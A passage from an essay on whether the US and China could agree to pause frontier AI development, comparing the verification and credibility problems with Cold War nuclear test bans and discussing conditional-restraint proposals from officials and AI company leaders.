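A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and in 1979 instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet test of only half a kiloton. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, and its electricity use gives some idea of how busy it is, but neither shows whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Better algorithms can also improve a model without any new data centre. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more, but each government would suspect them of stealing designs.

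Officials have sometimes exaggerated such difficulties, though. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring to keep testing. (Paine had worked on the 1986 House measure.) American negotiators also said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection. In July 1989 Soviet physicists flew a neutron detector past one of their own cruisers and detected a warhead from as far as 70 metres. Chinese and American engineers could similarly test what outside instruments reveal about a cooperating data centre. These tests would not catch a determined cheat, but they would provide measurements to replace some of the argument.

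### Unequal freedom to campaign

American campaigners can penalize their government for racing, but Chinese campaigners mostly cannot. Suppose only Washington faces the domestic penalty of 1. Washington will then pause if it thinks Beijing has at least a one-third chance of pausing, while Beijing will still pause only if it thinks Washington has at least a two-thirds chance. If each thinks the other has an even chance of pausing, Washington pauses and Beijing races, which is the result opponents of a pause fear.

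The history of Cold War nuclear testing does not support this fear. The Soviet Union had no mass movement against nuclear weapons in 1985, yet it stopped testing first, while the American government kept testing despite the freeze movement. The Reagan administration even obstructed the monitoring project by limiting visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days and keeping them away from the planned Nevada stations unless they first attended an official test demonstration. But Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to limit the arms race, and Chinese leaders have so far shown no comparable wish to slow AI development.

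### Conditional restraint

In a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance asked what would happen if the United States paused AI development and China did not. This is a good objection to pausing alone, but not to a proposal that each country pause only while the other does. The 1986 House measure took that approach to nuclear tests.

Some advocates have begun asking for such commitments. In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promise to stop developing frontier models if the other companies did. At Davos the following January, Hassabis indicated that he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Amodei said there that he would also prefer a slower pace, but that an enforceable agreement with China would be very hard to reach.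 He proposed denying China advanced chips, which would leave a few Western companies to agree on the pace among themselves.

A promise to stop once everyone else stops is easy to make if the speaker expects that they never will. Gorbachev's offer was more credible because he stopped nuclear testing first and let American monitoring instruments in. No official in Washington or Beijing is known to have offered to slow AI development if the other government did.

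Conditional restraint also makes an accusation of cheating a reason to resume the restricted activity. In October 2025 Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His administrations have accused Russia and China of small secret tests, but von Hippel and colleagues write that those administrations have offered no evidence against Russia and only ambiguous seismic evidence against China. A conditional agreement on AI would need someone both governments trusted to judge such claims, and evidence about AI would usually be harder to interpret than seismic data.
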